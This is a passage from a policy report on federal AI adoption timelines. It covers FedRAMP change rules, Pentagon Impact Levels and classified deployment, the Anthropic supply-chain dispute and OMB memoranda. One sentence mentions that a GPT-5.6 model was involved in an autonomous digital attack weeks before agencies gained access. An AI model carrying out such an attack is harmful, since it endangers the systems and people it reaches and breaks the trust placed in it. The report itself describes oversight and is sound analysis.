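| Change of class | Moving the whole service from Class B to Class C | Undergo a new assessment |

Under these rules, GPT-5.6 was probably an adaptive change. OpenAI could have switched it on first and told agencies up to two weeks later, so FedRAMP's notice period does not explain the 27 days. OpenAI's own preparations are a more likely reason.

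The vendor decides which kind of change it is making. In draft guidance from 2025, FedRAMP made the vendor "solely responsible" for the choice, and the 2026 rules require it to keep records of its reasoning, which FedRAMP can demand to see. FedRAMP can also make a vendor seek approval in advance if it is already under a formal plan to correct its failings. Still, a vendor in a hurry has an incentive to call a change adaptive.

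Whether an AI change counts as adaptive or transformative depends mainly on what happens to agencies' data, and hardly at all on the new model's capability or reliability. A crisis team could therefore find that a tool it approved in spring now runs a far more capable model with different weaknesses. This is excellent for speed, but it is harder to say whether it is safe, especially since one of the GPT-5.6 models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack only weeks before agencies got access.

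The crisis team might lose time on transformative changes. Suppose its certified chatbot works well, but the team needs the vendor to connect it to another company's live database of hospital outages. Thirty business days is six weeks, and in the earlier example of an emergency with 60 days of warning, the lead time could be no more than 35 days. An exception in the rules lets a vendor make even a transformative change immediately during "an emergency or incident" and supply the notices and assessment later. The wording suggests that FedRAMP was thinking mostly of trouble in the vendor's own systems. A vendor that wanted to use the exception for a customer's emergency would do well to ask FedRAMP beforehand whether it applies, and to include the procedure in its certification documents, where FedRAMP says emergency procedures should be.

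### Classes A to D in November 2026

The Consolidated Rules also opened 20x to vendors generally. Bennet (2026), in *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*, gave August 3 as the opening date for Class A and August 31 for Classes B and C. Class B is for light or small-scale use that an agency's essential work does not depend on. Class C is for services that a whole agency might use or that are part of important government systems. FedRAMP (2026) presents the classes as steps, so a vendor can start small and pay for more assurance as agencies show interest.

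By early November, as Will reported, the numbers under 20x were still small:

| Class | Closest old level | Full 20x certifications | Pilot 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry level) | 7 | None reported |
| B | Low | 0 | 12, including Google's Gemini for Government |
| C | Moderate | 1 (Perplexity) | About 14, including ChatGPT |
| D | High | 0 | None reported |

Perplexity's certification came about nine weeks after Class C was due to open. This is the best available figure for how long a full 20x certification takes, but it is optimistic because it describes the fastest applicant. Perplexity may also have prepared much of its evidence before the opening date. Most products that have started the process have not finished it, so nobody can yet know the typical time.

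The gap at Class D matters most for emergencies. GAO noted that agencies typically use the high level for law enforcement, emergency services, financial and health systems, which is roughly what the crisis team works with. A vendor cannot yet serve such a team through 20x. FedRAMP published proposed requirements for a Class D pilot only in October 2026. The older process still offers the high level, but Bennet reported that FedRAMP will phase out its agency route on June 11, 2027. If 20x has no working Class D by then, FedRAMP will have closed one route before opening another, which is what the House committee complained about in 2024.

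In July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs clarified that a cloud company does not need an existing FedRAMP certification to win a contract, according to *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026). Vendors can therefore work on the contract and the certification at the same time.

### Staff and leadership

Automation reduces the paperwork, but people still review the packages, and Waterman has said he cannot hire the staff he needs. In July 2026 he wrote on LinkedIn that his office needed experienced technology professionals and that federal hiring was "terribly broken". He added that the legal preference for veterans was "brutally unfair" when it prevented his office from considering other candidates. GSA put him on leave on July 31, three days before Class A was due to open, and its administrator said the agency had "zero tolerance" for remarks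 disparaging veterans. Waterman was back at work in the last week of August, according to *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave* (Will, 2026).

The program seems to have coped without its director, since Class A certifications began in August while he was away. But he reports to the head of GSA's Technology Transformation Services, a post that at least three people held in about a year. Thomas Shedd held it in August 2025, and Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, became acting head in February 2026. In August, the Treasury Department's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, took it on as one of three acting roles at GSA (Edwards 2026, *Treasury's Sam Corcos Takes On 3 GSA Roles*). None of this shows that certifications slowed down. But FedRAMP's speed in 2026 is weak evidence that it will be fast in 2028, because so much of that speed seems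 to depend on a few determined people.

### The agency's own decision

A certified service still needs an ATO from each agency that uses it. OpenAI acknowledged this in April when it said that use of ChatGPT Enterprise was "subject to each agency's policies and authorization decisions". FedRAMP can examine whether a vendor encrypts its data and repairs its servers, but each agency is responsible for managing its own accounts and settings. FedRAMP cannot tell, for example, whether a crisis team has closed former employees' accounts or kept activity logs switched on.

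Many agencies are not ready to do this quickly. In his December 2025 letter to the FedRAMP Board, Waterman wrote that most agencies had not updated their security policies as the law required, and he blamed FedRAMP for never giving them a clear starting point. He promised sample policies and security plans. For the prioritized AI services, he also planned to have FedRAMP's assessors review the evidence with agency officials. This help is sensible, but it takes staff time at both FedRAMP and the agencies, and that time would quickly run out if an emergency made 20 agencies want the same tool in the same week.

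It is also hard to tell how fast agencies act once a service is certified. Perplexity's certification at first opened its product to only two agencies, GSA and the Department of Agriculture. According to its changelog, FedRAMP (2026) stopped publishing how many agencies had reused each certification in July 2026, so outsiders can no longer use its marketplace to track a tool's spread among agencies after certification.

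## Getting AI models onto military and classified networks

A FedRAMP certification meets only some of the requirements for putting a vendor's product on a military network, and it doesn't cover classified networks. In 2026, ChatGPT took nearly seven months to go from an announcement to use on the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal. The Pentagon took about as long to replace one company's models on its classified systems, even though the president had ordered the change.

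### What the Impact Levels demand

Suppose a Pentagon crisis team wants the same incident-merging tool as the civilian team. The Impact Level (IL) of the information the Pentagon team puts into the tool determines what the vendor must do.

IL5, the highest level for unclassified information, covers sensitive material such as a list of weak points in a base's power supply. The vendor must run the tool in a cloud that separates government data from other customers' data, vet its administrators, and route military traffic through connection points that the Pentagon monitors.

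A tool that handles secret information must meet IL6, which requires a government-only cloud on a different network. The cloud must be in approved buildings, and its operators need clearances. The vendor can reuse much of its IL5 evidence but needs a new authorization and usually a second installation.

IL7 is less clearly defined. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) called it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* described it as covering top secret data. DISA's cloud guide only goes up to the secret level, so a tool at IL7 must meet the requirements of whoever runs the network, often an intelligence agency.

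Intelligence agencies have their own rules, chiefly Intelligence Community Directive 503 from the Director of National Intelligence. The directive takes the same general approach to risk as the rest of government, but each agency appoints its own authorizing officials, and other directives cover personnel security and secure facilities. Even if the Pentagon has approved a tool for secret data, a CIA analyst cannot use it on the agency's top secret network until a CIA official authorizes it.

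### The Risk Management Framework

At every level, the office that wants the tool works through some version of the Risk Management Framework, a seven-step process that NIST publishes and the Pentagon applies through its Instruction 8510.01. For the incident-merging tool, the steps would go roughly like this:

1. Prepare: the office names the official who will make the decision and finds out which protections the cloud already provides, such as guarded buildings and encrypted disks.
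2. Categorize: staff rate separately the harm that a leak, tampering and an outage would do. The tool might score moderate for a leak and high for the other two.
3. Select: these ratings give a starting list of security controls, which staff adjust to fit the tool.
4. Implement: engineers put the controls in place and record how they did it.
5. Assess: someone independent tests the controls, and the office sets a date for fixing each weakness.
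6. Authorize: the official accepts the remaining risk, accepts it with conditions, or refuses.
7. Monitor: staff watch for new flaws and changes, and the official can withdraw the authorization.

NIST wrote these steps for all kinds of information systems, so most of the controls cover things like accounts, logs and encryption. The military has to test separately how often the tool confuses two hospitals, because an assessor could finish the whole process without finding out.

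### Why isolated networks are slower

The model behind a commercial chatbot runs in the vendor's data center. A classified network has no ordinary connection to that data center, so someone must install the model on machines inside the network. Frontier models need many specialized chips, which require space, power and cooling in a building approved for classified work. If an emergency triples a team's use of an AI tool, a civilian team can probably rent more capacity from its cloud provider, but a team on a classified network has only the chips already installed there, unless another office gives up its share.

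The people who maintain those machines need clearances, and so does their employer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went through an 18-month vetting process before the Pentagon's security agency granted it a top secret facility clearance, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A vendor that started such a process at the beginning of a fast AI emergency would not finish in time. A vendor can avoid some of the work by supplying its model to a company that already runs an approved system. Claude reached the military's classified work through a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company.

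Each new model then has to go through the same process. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so it trains a new model to replace the old one. Staff must bring the new model's files onto the isolated network by an approved route, such as a one-way transfer device or scanned physical media, and check that nobody has altered them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that cloud providers and the Pentagon test every new Claude model before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its behavior with set baselines and with human answers.

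Isolation benefits the military because the vendor cannot read its prompts, and cannot change or switch off a model once it is installed. But the vendor also cannot see the model's mistakes. If the tool started merging the wrong hospitals, a cleared engineer would have to study the error on site, or the crisis team would have to describe it to the vendor without revealing classified information.

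### Reciprocity and continuous authorization

Reciprocity, one of two established ways to avoid repeating all this work, lets one office accept another's security assessment. If the Army has tested the incident-merging tool, the Navy can read the Army's results and test only what differs on its own network. A Navy official must still decide whether to accept the risk, because the Army accepted it only for its own data, settings and connections. That official will also have to answer for any breach, which is a reason to distrust another office's testing and order more.

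Continuous authorization reduces the need to repeat security assessments. An ordinary authorization to operate (ATO) often expires after three years, and staff then redo much of the assessment. A Pentagon memorandum of February 2022 lets an official keep an authorization open instead, if the office monitors its controls in near real time, actively defends the system and builds its software through an approved, secure process. Developers could then add a new data feed to the crisis tool without restarting the authorization process.

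A new model is harder to vet than a new data feed. Automated checks can confirm that the files came from the right vendor and contain no known malicious code, but they provide little evidence of whether the new model is worse than the old one at noticing conflicting reports. Someone still has to test for that and judge the results, and an office can prepare by writing the tests before the emergency.

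### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025 the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, Katie Arrington, launched the Software Fast Track to speed up software approval. Vendors would supply a list of their product's components and an independent assessment of its security, and the Pentagon planned to use AI to help review the evidence. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a broader change, replacing its way of managing security risk with the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The new system has five phases (design, build, test, onboarding and operations), and its principles include automation, reciprocity and continuous monitoring.

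Both reforms sensibly target duplicated paperwork, but they do much less about chips or clearances. They also work best for a vendor that has collected its evidence since the design stage, so they would help a tool the Pentagon had been preparing for a year more than one it had just discovered.

The January 2026 AI strategy went further, setting a 30-day target for deploying new frontier models and giving a board the power to waive non-statutory requirements. That power could matter a great deal, because much of the detailed authorization procedure is Pentagon policy, not statute. But the board meets monthly, and the emergency in the earlier example allowed at most 35 days of lead time. Unless the board held special meetings, a team could lose most of that time waiting for the next meeting. Even if a waiver removed a review, the team would still need chips in a secure building and a cleared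 engineer to run them.

### ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

Getting a model onto even an unclassified network can take months, as the Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, shows. When the portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, officials said that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok would soon follow, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon announced on February 9, 2026 that it was adding ChatGPT. In mid-June OpenAI expected it to arrive in "early July", according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). On July 2 the Pentagon was still only planning to add models, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). ChatGPT and Grok went live on August 31, both at IL5.

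The launch came 203 days after the announcement and about eight weeks after the date OpenAI had given in June. Tucker (2026) wrote in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that it followed "months of security testing". OpenAI had also built a military version, ChatGPT Mil, and neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has said how much of the 203 days each task took. A missing contract was probably not the main cause of the delay, because OpenAI had held a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million since the summer of 2025.

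The 30-day target was in force throughout this period. The long wait suggests that the target is realistic only for vendors already on the network, though it doesn't prove that the Pentagon broke its own rule, since the 30 days run from a model's release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached civilian agencies within 27 days because they entered a service that FedRAMP had already certified. For a vendor starting outside, 203 days is a better estimate, and probably an optimistic one, because few vendors would get as much attention from senior officials as OpenAI did.

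The approval also covered less than the crisis team would need. ChatGPT Mil launched as a chat product for document-heavy work, with more features to follow. Connecting it to live hospital data would require further approval.

### Eight agreements for classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the War Department announced agreements to deploy AI on classified networks at IL6 and IL7 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon had approved the companies' models for those networks, but a Pentagon spokesperson told the same outlet that some of the companies were still finalizing details. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had full authorization, and the Pentagon did not say when any model would be available.

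Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that the eight agreements covered makers of proprietary models, open-source efforts, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which can host other companies' models, so eight agreements do not mean eight models. Around the same time, Andrew Mapes, a senior Pentagon AI official, said that the department wanted to extend GenAI.mil itself to IL6 and IL7. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, Mapes expected more models on the portal "within the next few months".

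The best evidence of which models run on classified systems comes from remarks that Michael made to reporters on September 10. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted him as saying that users of Maven, Palantir's military data-analysis system, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. His remarks indicate that OpenAI's models and Grok, which comes from SpaceX's AI division, are in use, but he did not say at which Impact Level, and he had a strong incentive to praise the replacements. For the other companies, the public evidence as of December mostly shows permission or agreement, not use. Permission does not always lead to use. Microsoft had announced in April 2025 that its cloud could offer OpenAI's models at every classification level, yet Claude was the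 only model from GenAI.mil's original partners that the military had built into its classified work.

### The dispute with Anthropic

That early lead made Claude hard to replace when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over contract terms. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, while they were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The January 2026 strategy then required similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

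Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the law and elected leaders should decide how the military uses its tools, and that no vendor should have a veto. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26.

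The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on March 3, a label that normally applies to foreign companies. A few days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

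Michael had written in a memorandum giving the Pentagon's reasons that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during military operations. He also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

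### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two different laws, so the case went to two courts. On August 27 the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law before that court concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The judge found that Anthropic did not fit this definition, that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism, and that Anthropic should have had a hearing first. By then the government had conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The judge stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

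The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, hears challenges to designations under it. On April 8 that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court upheld the designation two to one on September 25. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, the majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower law. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

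The two courts also drew different conclusions from the way models reach military networks. The California judge reasoned that Anthropic cannot access a model after it is installed and that the Pentagon can test each new one first. The D.C. Circuit replied in effect that this protects only the model already in place. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Both descriptions are accurate. How much the Pentagon should worry depends on whether its tests would catch an unwanted change, and neither ruling settles that technical question.

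Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as aimed at deception, not at a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking a designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, made a related complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it probably would. The designation remains in effect while the request is pending.

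### How long replacement took

Agencies stopped using Claude much faster than the Pentagon could replace it:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the president's order |
|---|---|---|
| GSA and the Office of Personnel Management cut off access to Claude | February 27 | 0 |
| Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies | May 1 | 63 |
| Maven completes its move to other models | "Months" before September 10 | Probably under 135 |
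| Pentagon has moved about 90 percent of its classified work | September 10 | 195 |
| BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools | October 5 | 220 |

The migration dates come from Michael's September remarks and from BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Maven estimate assumes that "months" meant at least two. The Pentagon took slightly longer than both the president's six months and its own 180 days.

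These figures could overstate or understate how long a switch would take in an emergency. Offices given six months often use all six, so a team under real pressure might move a single tool much faster. Reluctance may also have slowed the change. Federal News Network reported that many in government thought Claude better than its competitors and that military users had been slow to give it up. But the Pentagon had advantages that a crisis team would lack. The president and the defense secretary were demanding the change, other frontier vendors already held Pentagon agreements, and Claude kept running during the transition, so nobody had to work without a tool. An agency that lost its only supplier during an emergency, through a dispute, a hack or a bankruptcy, might have no tool to use while it switched.

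The government also made exceptions for a capability it wanted. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Officials discussed working with the company on it, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. So officials may still be able to use a banned tool in a crisis if the vendor is still willing to help and the tool already works on the network where they need it.

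Maven's move may have taken much less than 135 days, but even half that would be nearly twice the 35 days in the earlier example. Having a second model already on the same network would shorten the wait far more than a faster ATO, because staff would only have to connect it to their data, test it on their own tasks and learn its weaknesses. Michael similarly called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on one model, whichever company made it. But each spare model uses some of a classified network's limited chips, and someone has to keep testing its updates even when nobody urgently needs it.

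## What White House budget office memoranda require of agencies using AI

Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memoranda address the risk that an AI tool with an authorization to operate (ATO) may still give bad advice. Their strictest requirements apply to AI that shapes serious decisions. They set no waiting period, so any delay depends mostly on how fast an agency's own staff can test a tool and write up the results.

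### From the 2024 rules to the 2025 rules

The Biden administration issued the first set of requirements in March 2024 in M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Agencies had to name a chief AI officer. By December 1, 2024, they also had to apply minimum safeguards to any AI that significantly affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. M-24-18, issued in September 2024, made agencies apply the same safeguards to AI they bought, as Friedler and Selbst explain in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025).

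On April 3, 2025, the Trump administration replaced both earlier memoranda. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers how they buy it. In a White House (2025) release, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". According to a fact sheet cited by MeriTalk, chief AI officers would become "change agents and AI advocates".

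The rules changed less than this language suggests. Friedler and Selbst found the continuity more striking than the differences, though Friedler contributed to the 2024 memorandum and so has a stake in the matter. OMB kept the chief AI officers, public inventories of AI uses, testing, impact assessments and the duty to stop using AI that does not comply. It merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into a single category, high-impact AI, and removed elections and many uses in education from the list of uses presumed to fall under it.

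*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) identifies several safeguards that OMB dropped or loosened. Agencies no longer have to give the public plain-language notice of these systems, offer people a way to opt out, or actively monitor for discrimination. The independent reviewer can now be anyone in the agency who did not help develop the system; previously, it had to be the chief AI officer or an advisory board. OMB also gave agencies more time, so one that had missed the December 2024 deadline now had until April 2026 to document the new practices.

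A third memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025 and appears to be OMB's latest specifically on AI. These are the main deadlines under the current rules:

| Memorandum | What agencies must do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Name a chief AI officer | June 2, 2025 |
| | Publish a compliance plan and, at large agencies, an AI strategy | September 30, 2025 |
| | Update internal technology policies and write one for generative AI | December 29, 2025 |
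| | Document the minimum practices for high-impact AI | April 3, 2026 |
| M-25-22 | Put the required terms in AI contracts | Solicitations from September 30, 2025 |
| | Update buying procedures | December 29, 2025 |
| M-26-04 | Put terms on truthfulness and neutrality in contracts for language models | Solicitations after December 11, 2025 |
| | Update buying policies to match | March 11, 2026 |

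### When the crisis team's tool would be high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on matters such as people's rights, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. OMB lists uses that it presumes are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of emergency services. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, who can overrule the official. The agency must also publish a summary of the decision.

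Suppose the crisis team uses its tool to merge hospital reports into a timeline, and an analyst checks every entry against the originals before anyone acts. The team's decisions then rest mainly on the reports, so the tool probably isn't high-impact. But then the attack spreads to 40 hospitals overnight. Nobody has time to check the entries, and the team's leader sends the only spare generators to the hospital at the top of the tool's list. The tool's output is now a principal basis for a decision about human safety, although neither the software nor its ATO has changed. If the agency hasn't already done the work that high-impact AI requires, it must stop using the tool or get a waiver in the middle of the crisis.

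Some officials would be less likely to classify the tool as high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told "overly cautious" agencies that most uses of AI in hiring are not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasoned that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, because the official's review justifies the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, replied that under this reading a tool can strongly affect an outcome without being subject to the safeguards.

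OPM wrote its test for hiring, but it is reasonable for other decisions if officials really do the review. A team leader with two minutes to choose between hospitals could not do that review. OMB also states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so having a person click "approve" does not determine whether the AI is high-impact.

Agencies already classify similar tools differently. Brookings found that, within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), Immigration and Customs Enforcement treated tools as not high-impact if their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labeled its tools high-impact, though it noted that their output was not the sole basis for a decision. Two offices at the Justice Department gave opposite labels to what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend. The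 crisis team would be safest assuming from the start that its tool is high-impact.

### The seven minimum practices

OMB requires seven practices for high-impact AI. For the incident-merging tool, they might look like this:

| Practice | What the crisis team might do |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Run the tool on past incident reports and count how often it confuses two hospitals |
| Impact assessment | Record the tool's purpose, data, costs and possible harms, have an uninvolved colleague review the record, and get a signature from the official accepting the risk |
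| Ongoing monitoring | Regularly compare a sample of timelines with the original reports |
| Training | Show analysts which mistakes the tool tends to make |
| Human oversight | Have a named person approve each use of the output, and keep a manual method ready |
| Remedies or appeals | Let a hospital that lost help because of a false entry get a quick review by a person |
| Feedback | Give analysts and hospitals a way to report errors |

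The team must finish the testing and the impact assessment before using the tool. The other practices continue during use, but the team needs people and procedures ready for them. None of this requires access to the model's inner workings, because OMB lets agencies test a commercial service by sending it queries and examining the answers.

A well-prepared team could probably do this work in days, especially if it had old reports with known errors to test against. OMB also encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, so a team that had assessed the tool for hurricanes might only need to assess what is different about a cyberattack. A team starting from nothing would have to find test data, a reviewer and an official willing to sign. It would also need an ATO, because OMB treats accepting the AI's risks and accepting the system's security risks as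 separate decisions.

Updates to the model could undo some of this work. Agencies must reassess a tool after a significant modification, including a change in performance that makes earlier tests misleading. But because FedRAMP often lets a vendor switch models before telling agencies, the crisis team could spend up to two weeks relying on an assessment of a model it was no longer using. A contract requiring advance notice would solve this, though the vendor might ask for more money or update the tool less often.

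### Pilots, waivers and national security systems

OMB exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still follow the practices where practicable and, where possible, let people who interact with the AI opt out. Langevin notes that this exemption is new. It would let the crisis team try the tool on a few hospitals' reports before finishing the full assessment, but the team would still need the ATO.

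Outside a pilot, the chief AI officer can waive one or more practices for a particular tool. The officer must first assess the tool's risks in context and conclude in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. M-24-10 allowed waivers on the same two grounds in 2024, in nearly the same words, although Langevin considers the current grounds broader.

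An AI-driven attack on hospitals could plausibly meet the second ground, but the agency's chief AI officer would have to be available, because OMB forbids the officer to delegate the decision. Some of these officers hold the post only temporarily or alongside another job, according to Langevin. One small agency, which supervises offenders in Washington, was still working out how to grant waivers when it published its compliance plan.

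DHS's October 2026 policy goes further by letting the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in its own AI directive, even the bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Experts warned about this power. The power presumably does not extend to OMB's minimum practices, because a department cannot rewrite a memorandum that binds it.

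M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that broadly includes classified systems and those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. Other policies, including the June 2026 presidential memorandum on faster deployment, govern these systems. OMB also encourages, but does not require, intelligence agencies to follow the practices for high-impact AI.

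As a result, two teams could face different rules for the same tool. A civilian team might need an impact assessment before relying on it to send out generators, while a Pentagon team on a secret network would not need one under M-25-21, even if the team's decisions could start a war. The Pentagon's AI uses are also exempt from the public inventories, so outsiders have less chance to find out how well it tests its models.

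### Extra terms for buying AI

OMB's memorandum M-25-22 requires agencies to decide early in a purchase, as far as practicable, whether they are likely to use the product in high-impact ways, tell bidders what documents this will require, and test what the bidders offer. Contracts must bar vendors from training publicly available models on an agency's nonpublic data without the agency's consent. They must also let the agency check the tool regularly, and any independent evaluation should use data that the vendor cannot see. The memorandum exempts ordinary commercial products with some AI inside, such as word processors.

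The contracts must also make it easier to change vendors, for example by letting the agency move its data elsewhere. These terms take time to negotiate but could save far more time later. A civilian agency whose records are locked into one company's format could have as much trouble leaving that company as the Pentagon had replacing Claude.

M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), carries out a presidential order against "woke AI". It requires that large language models bought by agencies be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and not favor ideological dogmas. At a minimum, an agency must request the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, and does not cover national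 security systems.

One of OMB's examples, a model that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, is close to the crisis team's tool. OMB expects truthfulness to matter more than neutrality for such a model. Large AI developers already publish most of the required documents, so complying should rarely take long. It could take longer for a small vendor that builds its product on another company's model and needs that company's help to answer questions.

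Hickok (2026) criticized M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinizing existing contracts too weakly. These features weaken the check on bias, but they also keep the delay short. Agencies also struggled to keep up. The Energy Department issued its implementing instructions, *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), on May 8, about two months after OMB's deadline for updating policies. GSA has since written its own AI contract terms, which are due to take effect on October 19, 2026 (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

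### Whether the memoranda slow adoption

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in force in July 2025, drawn from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. The count is a poor guide to lead time, partly because no agency has to meet all 94 requirements to use one tool. Many apply to a single office, such as the National Science Foundation's duty to review an AI scholarship program, and others are annual reports or strategies. GAO's summary groups the duties of agencies in general under nine headings. The count also leaves out FedRAMP, the ATO and ordinary contracting rules, which probably delay a new tool more.

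The inventories are better evidence: agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, which Brookings reports is 69 percent more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Clearer reporting instructions explain some of the rise, but rules that allowed this much growth cannot have been a general barrier. The minimum practices apply only to high-impact uses, which made up 445 of the total, or about 12 percent.

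Adoption may still have been slower where the practices do apply. The number of uses in the stricter category rose by only 27 percent, from 351 in 2024. The requirements may have deterred agencies, most new uses may have been routine office tasks, or officials may have become more willing to label a use as low-risk. Some evidence supports the last explanation. Of the uses that Brookings could match across both years, 32 lost their stricter label, more than half of them because officials decided that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The 32 included tools for sorting threats at FBI field offices, a task close to what the crisis team wants to do.

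Brookings also found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed in 2025 lacked some required information about how agencies were managing risk. This does not prove that the agencies skipped the work, because some may have tested their tools without recording it, and Brookings counted safeguards listed as "in process" as missing. Agencies also had until April 2026 to document M-25-21's practices, so some may have been late under the rescinded rules but not under the new ones.

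Even so, these tools were in use while their risk paperwork was incomplete, so the paperwork cannot have delayed them for long. This suggests that enforcement is weak. OMB receives reports and can ask for more, but it leaves each agency to shut down its own noncompliant AI, and the memorandum gives the public no enforceable rights.

The inventories do not record tools that agencies never tried because the rules looked too hard. OPM's complaint about overly cautious agencies suggests there were some, at least in hiring. Langevin writes that small agencies may struggle to set up the required processes, and cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions required under earlier federal AI policies. A shortage of experts would explain both problems, since an agency without enough of them may either avoid a tool or deploy it without finishing the assessment.

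The rules are probably burdensome for some agencies and weakly enforced in others. Careful offices bear most of the delay, while careless ones proceed with little of the protection the rules are meant to provide. Cutting the requirements would help the careful offices but leave everyone with less evidence about which tools work. More testers and shared test sets would shorten the delay while preserving that evidence. Clear rules can also speed up agencies' use of AI. Technologists told Brookings that White House directives under both presidents had given them cover to try new things.

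### When the Paperwork Reduction Act applies

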